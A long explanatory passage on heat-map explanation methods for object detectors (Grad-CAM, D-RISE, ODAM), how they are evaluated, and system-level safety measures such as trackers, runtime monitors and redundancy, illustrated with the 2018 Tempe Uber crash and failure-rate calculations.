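*ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) shows why this is a problem for Grad-CAM, a popular classifier method. Inside a network, an image becomes a stack of feature maps, grids of numbers that are high where a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by the gradient of the output with respect to that map, averaged over the whole grid. Suppose a feature map has a value of 5 both at the pedestrian behind the van and at a cyclist across the road. The gradient of the pedestrian's score is 0.4 at the pedestrian and 0 at the cyclist. The average over these two positions is 0.2, so both get a heatmap value of 5 × 0.2 = 1. An engineer can see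 from the heatmap where the people are, but not which of them led to this detection.

### D-RISE: hiding parts of the image

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, avoid gradients altogether. They hide random parts of the image and measure how much the detection changes, as Petsiuk, Das and Saenko had done for classifiers in *RISE* (2018). The detector version, D-RISE, works like this:

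1. Create 5,000 random masks. Each starts as a grid of 16 × 16 cells, and each cell has a 50% chance of staying visible. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, with soft edges and a random shift.
2. Apply each mask to the image and run the detector on the result.
3. Compare every raw box from the masked image with the target detection, using the similarity s below.
4. Take the highest similarity as the weight of that mask.
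5. Multiply each mask by its weight and add up all the masks.

The similarity of a box to the target is

s = IoU × (similarity of the class probabilities) × (object score)

where the middle factor is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of probabilities. Detectors without a separate object score omit the last factor. Suppose a mask hides the van, and the best remaining box has values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The weight is 0.50. If another mask hides the pedestrian's head and the values drop to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, the weight is only 0.06. Because the factors are multiplied, a box in the right place with the wrong label counts for little, and so does the reverse.

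Each pixel is visible in about 2,500 of the masks. If the average weight is 0.40 when the head is visible and 0.25 when a patch of sky is visible, the head gets a total of 1,000 and the sky 625. Even irrelevant background therefore gets some heat, and only the differences between regions matter. Random variation in the masks adds speckles. Resolution is limited because each grid cell is 40 pixels wide in a 640 × 640 image, as wide as the pedestrian in the earlier IoU example. Petsiuk and colleagues tried finer grids, which need more masks to give an equally smooth map.

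D-RISE needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, so a carmaker could apply it to a supplier's detector without seeing the weights. It can also explain a missed object, because an engineer can draw any box as the target. In one image, the detector missed a backpack, but the D-RISE map highlighted its straps. This suggested that the network had learned relevant features and that the failure occurred later, for example in non-maximum suppression. If the map had highlighted nothing relevant, that would have suggested that the network had not learned the features.

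D-RISE's main drawback is that it is slow. On a data-centre graphics card, it took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN, which is fast enough for an investigator but too slow to help a driver on the road.

### ODAM: keeping the gradient in place

Zhao and Chan's method, ODAM, changes the step in which Grad-CAM loses the location. It keeps a separate gradient for each position:

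H = ReLU( Σₖ Φ(∂Y/∂Aₖ) ∘ Aₖ )

Aₖ is feature map k, Y is the output to be explained, Φ smooths the gradient slightly, and ∘ multiplies the two grids position by position. ReLU removes negative values, leaving only regions that raised the output. Without the smoothing, the pedestrian in the example above gets 5 × 0.4 = 2 and the cyclist gets 0.

One map takes about 2 milliseconds, while a D-RISE run on the same detector takes about three minutes. The D-RISE run covers every detection in the image, so the gap is smaller in a crowded scene. Y can also be a single box coordinate. Maps for the class score tended to have their highest values near the centre of the object, while maps for the coordinates followed its outline. An engineer who wants to know why the lower edge of the pedestrian's box is too high can therefore compute a map for that edge alone.

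Heat maps that explain detections can also improve the detector. When two people stand close together, non-maximum suppression (NMS) may delete the box around one of them. Zhao and Chan keep both boxes if the correlation between their heat maps is 0.2 or less, because this indicates that different pixels produced them. They also retrained the network to make the maps of neighbouring objects more distinct. On CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowded scenes, recall rose from 93.2% to 95.5%, so the detector missed about a third fewer people. Processing time rose from 114 to 178 milliseconds per image.

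### How researchers test a heat map

A deletion test replaces the hottest pixels first and records how quickly the detection's confidence falls. If replacing a tenth of the image lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, those pixels mattered. An insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the hottest pixels first. Both tests summarise the result as the area under a curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. The pointing game checks whether the hottest pixel is inside the object. Zhao and Chan compared methods on COCO, using the detector FCOS:

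| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game, % | Heat on other objects, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.79 | 36.78 | 26.7 | 77.0 |
| D-RISE | 73.35 | 43.35 | 82.6 | 71.0 |
| ODAM | 72.68 | 50.33 | 91.9 | 34.8 |
| ODAM, retrained detector | 74.45 | 46.66 | 93.3 | 34.1 |

ODAM and D-RISE, the two detector methods, both clearly beat Grad-CAM, but ODAM's lead over D-RISE depends on the test and is tiny for deletion. D-RISE did much worse on CrowdHuman, where the hottest pixel in its heat map was inside the right box only 1.5% of the time. Zhao and Chan attribute this to the dataset's single class, which makes the class probabilities almost useless for telling boxes apart. The same problem could affect a runway detector, which also has only one class.

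The retrained detector did better in the pointing game but worse on deletion and insertion. This result is a reason for caution about the pointing game, which gives a map a higher score when it matches what a person expects. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a detector used ski poles as evidence for skis. In that case, a map fails the pointing game if it correctly puts its hottest point on the poles and passes if it misleadingly puts it on the skis.

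Researchers call a map plausible if it looks reasonable to people and faithful if it reflects what the network computed. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) cites evidence of a gap between the two in language models. The distinction is easy to overlook. For example, *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors, credits RISE's soft masks with producing smooth maps that are more consistent with human explanations, which concerns plausibility.

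Faithfulness is also hard to define precisely. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that the term leaves important choices open even when everyone agrees that it means representing the model's behaviour accurately. In deletion tests for detectors, for example, Zhao and Chan measure the drop in confidence, while Petsiuk and colleagues measure similarity to the original detection, including the box's position. Both tests also create images unlike any in the training data, so part of the drop may come from the strangeness of the image rather than the loss of evidence.

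Randomisation checks test whether a map depends on the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) gives the example of f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights must change the explanation. The paper's test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. If they look alike, an engineer can't use them to find faults in what the network learned. A second check compares the maps of a normally trained network with those of a network trained on shuffled labels. According to Cima and colleagues, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these checks, but guided backpropagation, a variant designed to give cleaner-looking maps, failed.

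*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both checks to pre-trained detectors. Petsiuk and colleagues report that randomizing the weights made D-RISE maps unintelligible, as it should. Passing the checks is only a minimum requirement. Grad-CAM passes them on classifiers, but on a detector it can't separate the pedestrian from the cyclist.

### Heat maps in a moving car

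In *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026) wanted explanations fast enough for driving. They rejected D-RISE as too slow for their detector, a transformer that combines data from six cameras and a laser scanner (LiDAR). The detector already calculates attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to each object query. The team averaged these weights over the network's layers and displayed them as a heat map.

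Attention weights do not always reflect what caused an output, so the team tested the weights by masking camera pixels and laser points in order of attention. When they masked the most attended regions first, the area under the accuracy curve was 12.2, compared with 17.3 for Grad-CAM and 52.2 for random masking. When they masked the least attended regions first, the area was 65.7, compared with 60.5 for Grad-CAM and 52.5 for random masking. The attention maps therefore contain information about which regions the detector needs.

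However, the method merges the attention of all confident detections into one map, and the test measures accuracy for the whole scene. A map that coloured in every detected box might also do well, because hiding the objects makes them hard to detect. The comparison did not include such a map, so the results do not show how much the attention map adds to the boxes already on the screen.

The team also installed a LiDAR-only version in a research car. It averaged 24.4 milliseconds per scan on a powerful desktop graphics card. A dashboard display showed the heat map, the uncertainty of each detection, and documents describing the model and its training data. This shows that a car can produce explanations in real time. The team did not test whether the display helps a person supervising the car make better decisions.

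### Explaining the uncertainty itself

A driver might want to know how certain the system is of its reasons. In *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles*, Ling, Wan and colleagues (2024) built a network that uses features from an object detector to choose among four driving actions and 21 reasons, such as stopping because of an obstacle. It also outputs an uncertainty for each action and reason, using the evidential approach described earlier.

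Suppose the network assigns a belief of 0.6 to "there is an obstacle" and 0 to "there is no obstacle". The remaining 0.4 is uncertainty. Dividing the number of options by the uncertainty gives a strength of 2/0.4 = 5. Multiplying the belief in an obstacle by this strength gives 0.6 × 5 = 3 units of evidence for it. Adding one unit to each option gives a Beta distribution with parameters 4 and 1, so the estimated probability of an obstacle is 4/5 = 0.8.

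The driver could then learn that the car is planning to stop for an obstacle on little evidence. The output does not identify the cause of the weak evidence, such as darkness, distance or an unfamiliar object. Because the reasons come from labels that people added to the training images, the network learns to output the reason an annotator would give, which may differ from what determined the action.

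ODAM could help explain the cause of the uncertainty, since Y can be any output with a gradient. An engineer could set Y to the variance of the lower edge of the pedestrian's box. The map should then highlight the area where the van hides the pedestrian's feet. If it highlighted a distant traffic light instead, the engineer would have reason to distrust the variance.

### Faults that explanations have exposed

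The charging-post detector that relied on pedestrians in the background is still one of the clearest real cases of a model using the wrong evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues cite another, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped an image classifier's heat maps and found that it relied on a watermark common in PASCAL VOC images of one class. Petsiuk and colleagues found no such anomaly when they grouped D-RISE maps for COCO in a similar way, but they did find that detectors often used the tap as evidence for a sink, even when the tap was outside the box. This cue is harmless in a kitchen, but a detector that needed a pavement in the image to recognise a pedestrian could be dangerous.

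Daedalean's aircraft detector once labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter, probably because its training images included a helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-shaped mast. Cima and colleagues say only that heat maps or similar methods could have helped to explain the error. People noticed the false detection without an explanation method, so the case is not evidence that such methods find faults that ordinary testing misses.

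Planted faults provide a more controlled test. Petsiuk and colleagues put a coloured dot at one corner of every box around a fire hydrant or stop sign in the training images. On clean test images, mAP for the two classes fell by a relative 11% and 13%. Moving the dot could make the detector report a hydrant where there was none, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles* (Hogan, 2025) used a similar design with markers on cars and added a control detector trained without them. These experiments are good evidence that a heat map can reveal a strong false cue to someone who knows what to look for, but they provide less evidence about subtle cues or about engineers who do not expect a fault.

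### What user studies have measured

Petsiuk and colleagues showed 32 online workers pairs of D-RISE maps, one from YOLOv3 and one from a smaller, much less accurate version. They used 242 objects that both detectors had found and collected five answers for each. Workers preferred the better detector's map in 50.2% of answers and the weaker detector's in 27.4%.

Zhao and Chan asked 40 people to rank four kinds of map for 120 objects by how reasonably each explained the detection. ODAM came first in 53.8% of 1,200 rankings and D-RISE in 35.1%. Both studies measured preferences and used only correct detections, so they cannot show whether a map helps anyone notice a wrong detection, which is what matters for safety.

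In another of Zhao and Chan's studies, participants had to identify which person in a crowd a heat map belonged to. They were right 94.0% of the time with ODAM, 60.7% with D-RISE and 14.2% with Grad-CAM. The effect is large, but a box around the person on a driver's display already gives the same information.

Trust is an even weaker proxy for good decisions. Ling and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Du and colleagues that linked higher trust in a car to explanations given before it did something unexpected. Higher trust improves safety only if the car is reliable enough to justify it.

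### Does explanation add safety evidence?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for using transparent models instead of black boxes when the stakes are high. A short list of rules is its own explanation, whereas a heat map is calculated separately and can be wrong about how the model reached its output. Cima and colleagues do not pursue transparent models for aircraft detection because they assume that such simple models could not perform well enough. That is plausible, since nobody has a short list of rules for recognising a pedestrian from pixels. Rudin's group has also developed networks that compare each input with learned prototypes, which people can inspect. But as Cima and colleagues note, the rest of such a network is as hard to follow as an ordinary one.

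One objection to requiring explanations is that a detector with a low enough miss rate on representative data is safe whether or not anyone can explain its detections. Passengers accept human pilots on similar terms. Cima and colleagues call the brain a black box for most complex decisions and argue that learning assurance explains a system better than anyone can explain those decisions. They also acknowledge that people can generally cope with situations outside their training, or at least explain their thinking. The comparison with pilots is therefore weaker when a detector meets something outside its training data, such as a pedestrian carrying a mattress.

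The testing argument is weakest in its assumption that the data are representative. If every hydrant in both the training and test images has a blue dot beside it, a detector that relies on the dot will score very well and the fault will stay hidden. A heat map could reveal it from a single image. Cima and colleagues say that correct data requirements would exclude such faults, for instance by requiring each object to appear at all times of day. But engineers can only balance the factors they have thought of, and nobody would have listed blue dots. This is the best argument for using explanations as safety evidence, and it supports using them during development rather than on the driver's display.

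Critics answer that heat maps can also hide faults. In Rudin's example, the maps for "husky" and "flute" look much alike on the same photograph of a dog. An engineer who saw only the "husky" map would probably be reassured. Cima and colleagues share this concern and recommend setting requirements for a map before choosing a method. They also recommend that engineers assume the network uses the data wrongly until they have enough evidence to reject that assumption. This is a sensible safeguard against engineers seeing what they hope to see, but it does not establish how many faults they would still miss.

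An experiment with planted faults could settle much of this dispute, because the researchers would know which detectors were faulty. They could train a set of detectors, half of them with a false cue that also appears in the test images. Engineers would then have equal time to approve or reject each detector. One group would get only extra testing tools, another would also get heat maps, and a third would get placebo maps that put a plausible hot spot in every box regardless of the network. A fourth group would judge prototype-based detectors trained on the same data. Each group would need to make roughly 90 independent judgements of faulty detectors to reliably distinguish a 50% success rate from a 70% one.

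Explanation would add safety evidence if the heat-map group rejected more faulty detectors than the testing group without rejecting more sound ones. If the placebo group approved more faulty detectors than the testing group, plausible maps would be causing misplaced trust. Rudin's position would gain support if the prototype group did best and its detectors missed no more pedestrians than the others. A separate trial with drivers or pilots would need to include false detections and missed objects, allow only a few seconds for each decision, and count wrong decisions instead of asking about trust.

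## The case for placing safety in the surrounding system

Even if heat maps helped engineers remove every fault they could find, a detector would still miss some pedestrians. System engineers therefore back up the detector with other sensors, a tracker that links detections over time, a runtime monitor, and a fallback such as braking.

*Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) argues that only an entire car, train or plane can be safe or unsafe. A neural network is a small part of that system, so no technique can make the network safe on its own. The paper also criticises research on uncertainty estimation for citing safety as a motive without explaining the connection. If no other component uses the estimated variance of a bounding box, estimating it does not change how the car drives.

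### Uncertainty as a fault detector

Aravantinos and Schlicht look for the connection in ISO 26262, the car safety standard. When engineers cannot make a failure rare enough by design, they add a safety mechanism that detects faults in operation and reacts to them. Building one takes three steps:

1. List the faults that matter. "Missed object" is too coarse, because missing a pedestrian and missing a bicycle may have different consequences.
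2. Find a way to detect each fault. An uncertainty estimate can do this if a threshold turns it into a yes or no.
3. Design a reaction, such as braking or relying on another sensor.

Engineers then measure the diagnostic coverage, the share of faults that the mechanism detects. Suppose the lower edge of the box is more than 10 pixels off for 2% of detected pedestrians. A high variance flags 90% of these bad boxes, but also 5% of the good ones. The coverage is therefore 90%, and 0.2% of all boxes have an undetected fault. Bad boxes that are flagged make up 1.8% of all boxes, and good boxes that are flagged make up 4.9%, so almost three in four warnings are false. With so many false warnings, slowing down slightly might be an acceptable response to each one, but an emergency stop would not.

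Aravantinos and Schlicht consider this kind of test more promising than asking whether an uncertainty of 0.3 is realistic, because there is no true uncertainty to compare it with. But the detector outputs no variance for pedestrians it misses, so coverage for them is zero unless another component detects them.

The list of faults also depends on what the other components can tolerate. Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, considers a planner that adds a fixed buffer around each box and otherwise uses the detector's output unchanged. If a vehicle extends beyond its box by more than the buffer, the planner may steer the car into it. Cheng therefore defines a critical area close to the car, based on factors such as the car's braking ability. Within this area, the detector must find every object and place each box within a fixed tolerance.

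In the critical area, Cheng also replaces non-maximum suppression with non-max-inclusion, which draws one box around all overlapping candidates. Two boxes that are each 40 pixels wide and offset horizontally by 10 pixels become one box 50 pixels wide. If they belong to two people, the car still avoids both, although the tracker will follow them as one wide object. Cheng accepts extra false alarms in automated cars, but considers them the greater danger in driver-assistance systems because needless braking can cause a rear-end collision.

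### What a tracker does with the variance

A threshold is enough for a warning, but a tracker uses the size of the variance. The Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, keeps an estimate x of an object's position and a variance P for that estimate. When a new measurement z arrives with variance R, the filter computes:

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x + K (z − x)

new variance = (1 − K) P

The gain K determines how far the estimate moves towards the measurement. It is close to 1 when the measurement is much more certain than the existing estimate.

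Suppose a pedestrian 12.9 metres away has just stepped behind the van. From earlier frames, the filter predicts a distance of 13 metres with a variance of 1. The detector now places the lower edge of the box 16 pixels too high, which gives a measured distance of 15 metres. At that distance, one pixel corresponds to 0.15 metres. The table compares a detector that gives the edge a realistic standard deviation of 8 pixels with one that gives it only 2:

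| | Realistic variance | Variance too small |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the measurement | 1.2 m | 0.3 m |
| Gain K | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| New estimate | 13.8 m | 14.8 m |
| New standard deviation | 0.77 m | 0.29 m |
| Estimate minus two standard deviations | 12.3 m | 14.3 m |

A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 13.8 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. With the realistic variance, the planner has to allow for a pedestrian at 12.3 metres, so it slows the car to about 47 km/h. The small variance makes it appear that the car has room to stop from 50 km/h, but if the pedestrian steps out, the car hits them at about 13 km/h.

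The small variance also makes it harder for other sensors to correct the error. Suppose a radar measures the true 12.9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. In the realistic case, the filter moves its estimate to 13.2 metres. With the small variance, the radar reading is 3.4 standard deviations from the estimate. A tracker that accepts only readings within three standard deviations would attribute the reading to a different object and ignore it. A tracker without that rule would move the estimate only to 14.4 metres.

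Even with a realistic variance, the filter becomes overconfident if the same error repeats. Cima and colleagues note that such filters assume errors that average zero, have a known variance and are uncorrelated from one frame to the next. The last assumption fails here because the van hides the pedestrian's feet in every frame. Suppose ten frames in a row, or a third of a second at 30 frames a second, each give 15 metres with the realistic standard deviation of 1.2 metres. The filter then estimates 14.7 metres with a standard deviation of 0.35 metres, because it treats one repeated error as ten independent ones. A tracker can limit this effect by using a larger R for successive frames or by modelling the error as something that changes slowly.

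### From a tentative track to a degraded mode

In Daedalean's aircraft detector, conventional software cuts each 12-megapixel camera image into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. A neural network finds aircraft in individual tiles, and a tracker, which is also conventional software, links the detections into tracks. Cima and colleagues keep the network's task this small because conventional software is easier to analyse for safety.

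A new detection starts a tentative track, which the system does not report to the pilot. Further detections confirm the track. If the network then misses the aircraft in some frames, the tracker can extrapolate its position, and the output labels each position as measured or extrapolated. The tracker deletes tracks that receive no new detections.

Suppose a car's tracker confirms an object when the detector finds it in at least three of five frames, and detections are independent across frames. A pedestrian detected in 90% of frames is confirmed 99.1% of the time. A false alarm that appears in 1% of frames is confirmed in about one of every 100,000 five-frame windows. But a pedestrian behind a van who is detected in only 40% of frames is confirmed 32% of the time. A planner that also received tentative tracks could ease off the accelerator for them and save hard braking for confirmed ones.

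A runtime monitor looks for conditions in which the tracks are unreliable. For Daedalean's system, Cima and colleagues suggest checking altitude, time of day, and the brightness and contrast of each part of the image. Checking each part matters because the sun may blind one corner while the average brightness stays normal. If a dark image is brightened before the check, it can pass even though the lost detail is still missing.

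Cima and colleagues also describe a monitor for an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the runway centreline while taxiing. The monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far off course, if a conventional vision algorithm's output differs from the network's, or if a learned check flags the image as unlike the training data. The system's designers do not rely on the learned check to enforce safety.

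When a monitor reports a problem, the system enters a degraded mode, in which it does less or hands over to something else. The hazard analysis by Cima and colleagues shows how much that report matters. It rates failures of the traffic detector both when it aids a pilot and when it is part of a fully autonomous aircraft.

| Failure | Aid to a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Detection lost and reported, no traffic threat | Minor | Minor |
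| Detection lost and reported, traffic threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
| Detection lost without a report, no traffic threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Detection lost without a report, traffic threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

The same failure of the same network can be minor or catastrophic, depending on whether the system reports it and what happens next. This strongly supports analysing the system as a whole. However, the low ratings in the pilot's column depend on assumptions, including that having the system does not make the crew less alert to other traffic.

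### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Highway Accident Report*. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, had cameras, radar and a laser scanner, and a human operator sat behind the wheel.

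The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h and was about 107 metres away. NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
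| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. A single position gives no velocity, so the system usually predicted the woman would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It never predicted that she would continue across the road. It could have predicted this for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

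At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. Within the software's braking limits (deceleration of at most 7 m/s², increasing by at most 5 m/s² each second), it needed about 42 metres to stop, so it could have stopped in time if it had predicted her path correctly at that point.

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding a collision required more braking than its limits allowed. By design, it then suppressed braking for one second so that the software could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Its first alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

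The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, but she had spent 34% of the driving time looking down, and she looked back at the road only about a second before impact. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the two sets of radars might interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

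The Tempe crash is good evidence that a detection protects people only if the system uses it properly. The pedestrian's changing labels were a sign of uncertainty, and the software responded by discarding the positions it needed most. A tracker that kept her position history separate from her label could have estimated her velocity however she was classified.

A stable "pedestrian" label would also have preserved her history, so the crash does not show that the detector's accuracy was unimportant. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the history, removed the braking delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data through the new software, which classified her correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This was the company's own simulation of a case its engineers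 already knew, and the new software also contained other changes.

### How many hours without a failure

Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Even a perfect record over that many trips would have been little evidence that fatal crashes were rare enough.

If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

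λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

After 50,000 trips without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/50,000, or about one failure in 17,000 trips. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure, equivalent to 1,000 cars driving day and night for 3.4 years. For 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same fleet would need about 340 years. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test must be more than 50% longer to show the same rate.

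The calculation also assumes that the software and the driving conditions stay the same. If an update retrains the detector, the earlier hours no longer count as evidence for the system on the road, unless engineers can show that the new version is at least as safe.

Although standards do not normally require software failure rates, Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that detectors behave somewhat like hardware that fails at random. Shifting a pedestrian slightly in the image may change the output, and engineers cannot predict which shifts will do so. A measured failure rate therefore makes sense for a detector, but road or flight testing alone cannot show that the rate is low enough for the most critical functions.

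### Two channels and a shared cause

Redundancy seems to make low miss rates easier to demonstrate, but Aravantinos and Schlicht note that it reduces failure rates only if the channels are independent. If a camera channel and a radar channel each miss 1% of objects and their misses are independent, both miss the same object in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of cases. Engineers can measure a 1% miss rate with a few thousand objects, which is far easier than demonstrating 0.01% directly.

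In each row below, both channels miss 1% of objects on average:

| Relationship between the channels | Objects missed by both |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% |
| Both miss 0.1% by day and 9.1% at dusk, with 10% of objects at dusk | 0.08% |
| A shared cause accounts for a tenth of each channel's misses | 0.11% |
| A shared cause accounts for half of each channel's misses | 0.50% |

In the dusk row, the channels are independent within each lighting condition, but they still miss the same object eight times as often as multiplying their miss rates would suggest, because both do badly in the same lighting. In the row where half the misses are shared, the second channel only halves the miss rate, leaving it 50 times higher than it would be if the channels were independent.

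A van can hide a pedestrian from both a camera and a laser scanner. Two networks trained on the same images may both fail to recognise a pedestrian carrying a mattress. Using different kinds of sensor helps in fog or darkness, but it does not remove every shared cause of failure.

Engineers can measure this dependence by testing both channels on the same objects. Among 30,000 objects, independent channels would both miss about 3, while channels that share a tenth of their misses would both miss about 32. At the failure rates required of aircraft, joint failures are too rare to count, so the claim of independence has to rest on arguments about sensors, power supplies, software and training data.

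The same problem affects successive frames from one camera. They show almost the same scene, so misses cluster. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 10⁻²⁰. If instead a miss in one frame raises the probability of a miss in the next to 90%, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.4%.

Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which changing a single pixel might correct, from runs of errors in situations where the task is harder or training data are scarce. They link isolated errors to aleatoric uncertainty and runs to epistemic uncertainty. That link does not always hold, because the van causes aleatoric uncertainty for as long as it blocks the view. They recommend measuring errors separately in different parts of the operating conditions, which does not depend on the link.

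### When the monitor or the fallback fails

Cima and colleagues analyse the whole system, but they reject the idea that a monitor can make an untrusted network acceptable. ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes such a design, in which a trusted monitor watches a complex function and switches to a simple, trusted controller when something goes wrong. Cima and colleagues object that recognising danger may be as hard as the original task. To notice that a detector has missed an aircraft, for example, a monitor must find the aircraft itself. If engineers can reliably build such a monitor, they might do better to put its abilities into the detector.

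This objection is strongest when a monitor has to repeat the whole task, and weaker when a simpler check is enough. A car can brake for a solid object in its path without knowing whether the object is a pedestrian or a bicycle. In Tempe, the system's trouble classifying the object would have mattered less if a separate check had used only the object's position and movement.

A learned monitor can also fail on the same inputs as the detector. Suppose it catches 95% of the detector's misses in familiar scenes but only 20% in unfamiliar ones. If half of the misses on the road happen in unfamiliar scenes, it catches 57.5% of them overall, although a test set of familiar scenes would show 95%. Its performance on the road depends on how well it recognises unfamiliar images, which engineers have to measure separately.

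Even a perfect monitor detects failures without making them less frequent. Cima and colleagues therefore conclude that the network, tracker and monitor together need a high assurance level, and that adding a separate system to limit their behaviour cannot lower the level required. Valentin's proposed certification framework also goes beyond monitoring, combining run-time error detection with networks designed to be less prone to common failures.

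The fallback also has to be safe. A taxiing aircraft or a car in a quiet street can usually stop, but Cima and colleagues point out that standing still may be dangerous on a motorway or a runway. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so if its traffic detector fails, a pilot or another sensor has to look for traffic. Switching to the fallback can also create hazards, because the monitor, switch and backup controller may interact in ways that nobody analysed.

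Relying on a human as the fallback is particularly doubtful. The low severity ratings for Daedalean's pilot aid depend on the crew staying alert, but the Tempe operator stopped watching the road for long periods. A pilot who is already flying the aircraft may stay more attentive than someone supervising an automated car, though engineers need evidence of this from trials with the actual system.

False alarms also give designers a reason to weaken the fallback, as Uber did with its braking delay. After removing the delay, the company reported no increase in false emergency braking, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop. That result does not show that the same change would be acceptable at motorway speeds.

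### Systems without a separate detector

All of these safeguards need an input such as a box, a variance or a track. An end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data directly into control commands, may provide none of them. Cima and colleagues mention a version for aircraft, in which a network moves the elevators, rudder and ailerons based on camera images. They prefer to limit the learned part to the smallest possible task.

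If a car controlled by an end-to-end network fails to brake for a pedestrian behind a van, an engineer may be unable to tell whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected them and output the wrong action. The network provides no detections to confirm over several frames and no measurement variance for a Kalman filter. Developers can train it to output bounding boxes as well, but its steering may not depend on them. A monitor that checks those boxes could then approve a dangerous command.

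End-to-end models also avoid a weakness of separate detectors, which can discard a pedestrian when their confidence falls below a set threshold. A network that carries its internal image features through to the driving decision could learn to slow down for faint evidence of a person. Testing must establish whether it does so reliably, and the same failure-rate arithmetic applies to it as to any other system.

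Engineers can still monitor an end-to-end model by checking its actions. For example, a separate radar or laser scanner could measure the free space ahead, and conventional software could reject any planned path that enters occupied space. This check doesn't require access to the network's internal workings, but it does need an independent way of finding obstacles, so the system again contains a separate detector whose missed obstacles affect safety. End-to-end models rule out many checks on individual detections, but they still allow a system-level safeguard if its sensors and software are independent enough of the network.

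## Whether uncertainty estimates are accurate and stay accurate when conditions change

Every safeguard that uses a detector's uncertainty needs that uncertainty to be accurate. If a tracker receives a standard deviation of 2 pixels when the correct value is 8, for example, the car can brake too late. The same network usually produces both the boxes and the uncertainty estimates, so fog or an unfamiliar object could make both wrong at once. If that happens regularly, a planner receives small uncertainties when it needs large ones, and the case for probabilistic detectors in critical systems becomes much weaker.

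### From one bin to a calibration error

Researchers measure calibration by sorting detections into bins of similar score and comparing each bin's average score with its share of correct detections. Suppose a bin holds 1,000 detections scored 0.9, and 780 are correct. The detector is overconfident by 0.9 − 0.78 = 0.12. With this many detections, the share would rarely shift by more than 3 percentage points by chance.

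Expected calibration error (ECE), a measure developed for classifiers, averages these gaps and gives each bin a weight equal to its share of the detections. Küppers and colleagues adapted it to detectors in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020). Their version, D-ECE, uses precision as the share of correct boxes:

D-ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |average score in bin j − precision in bin j|

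If the detector returns 3,000 more boxes with a gap of 0.02, D-ECE is 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.045. Papers usually multiply this by 100 and report 4.5.

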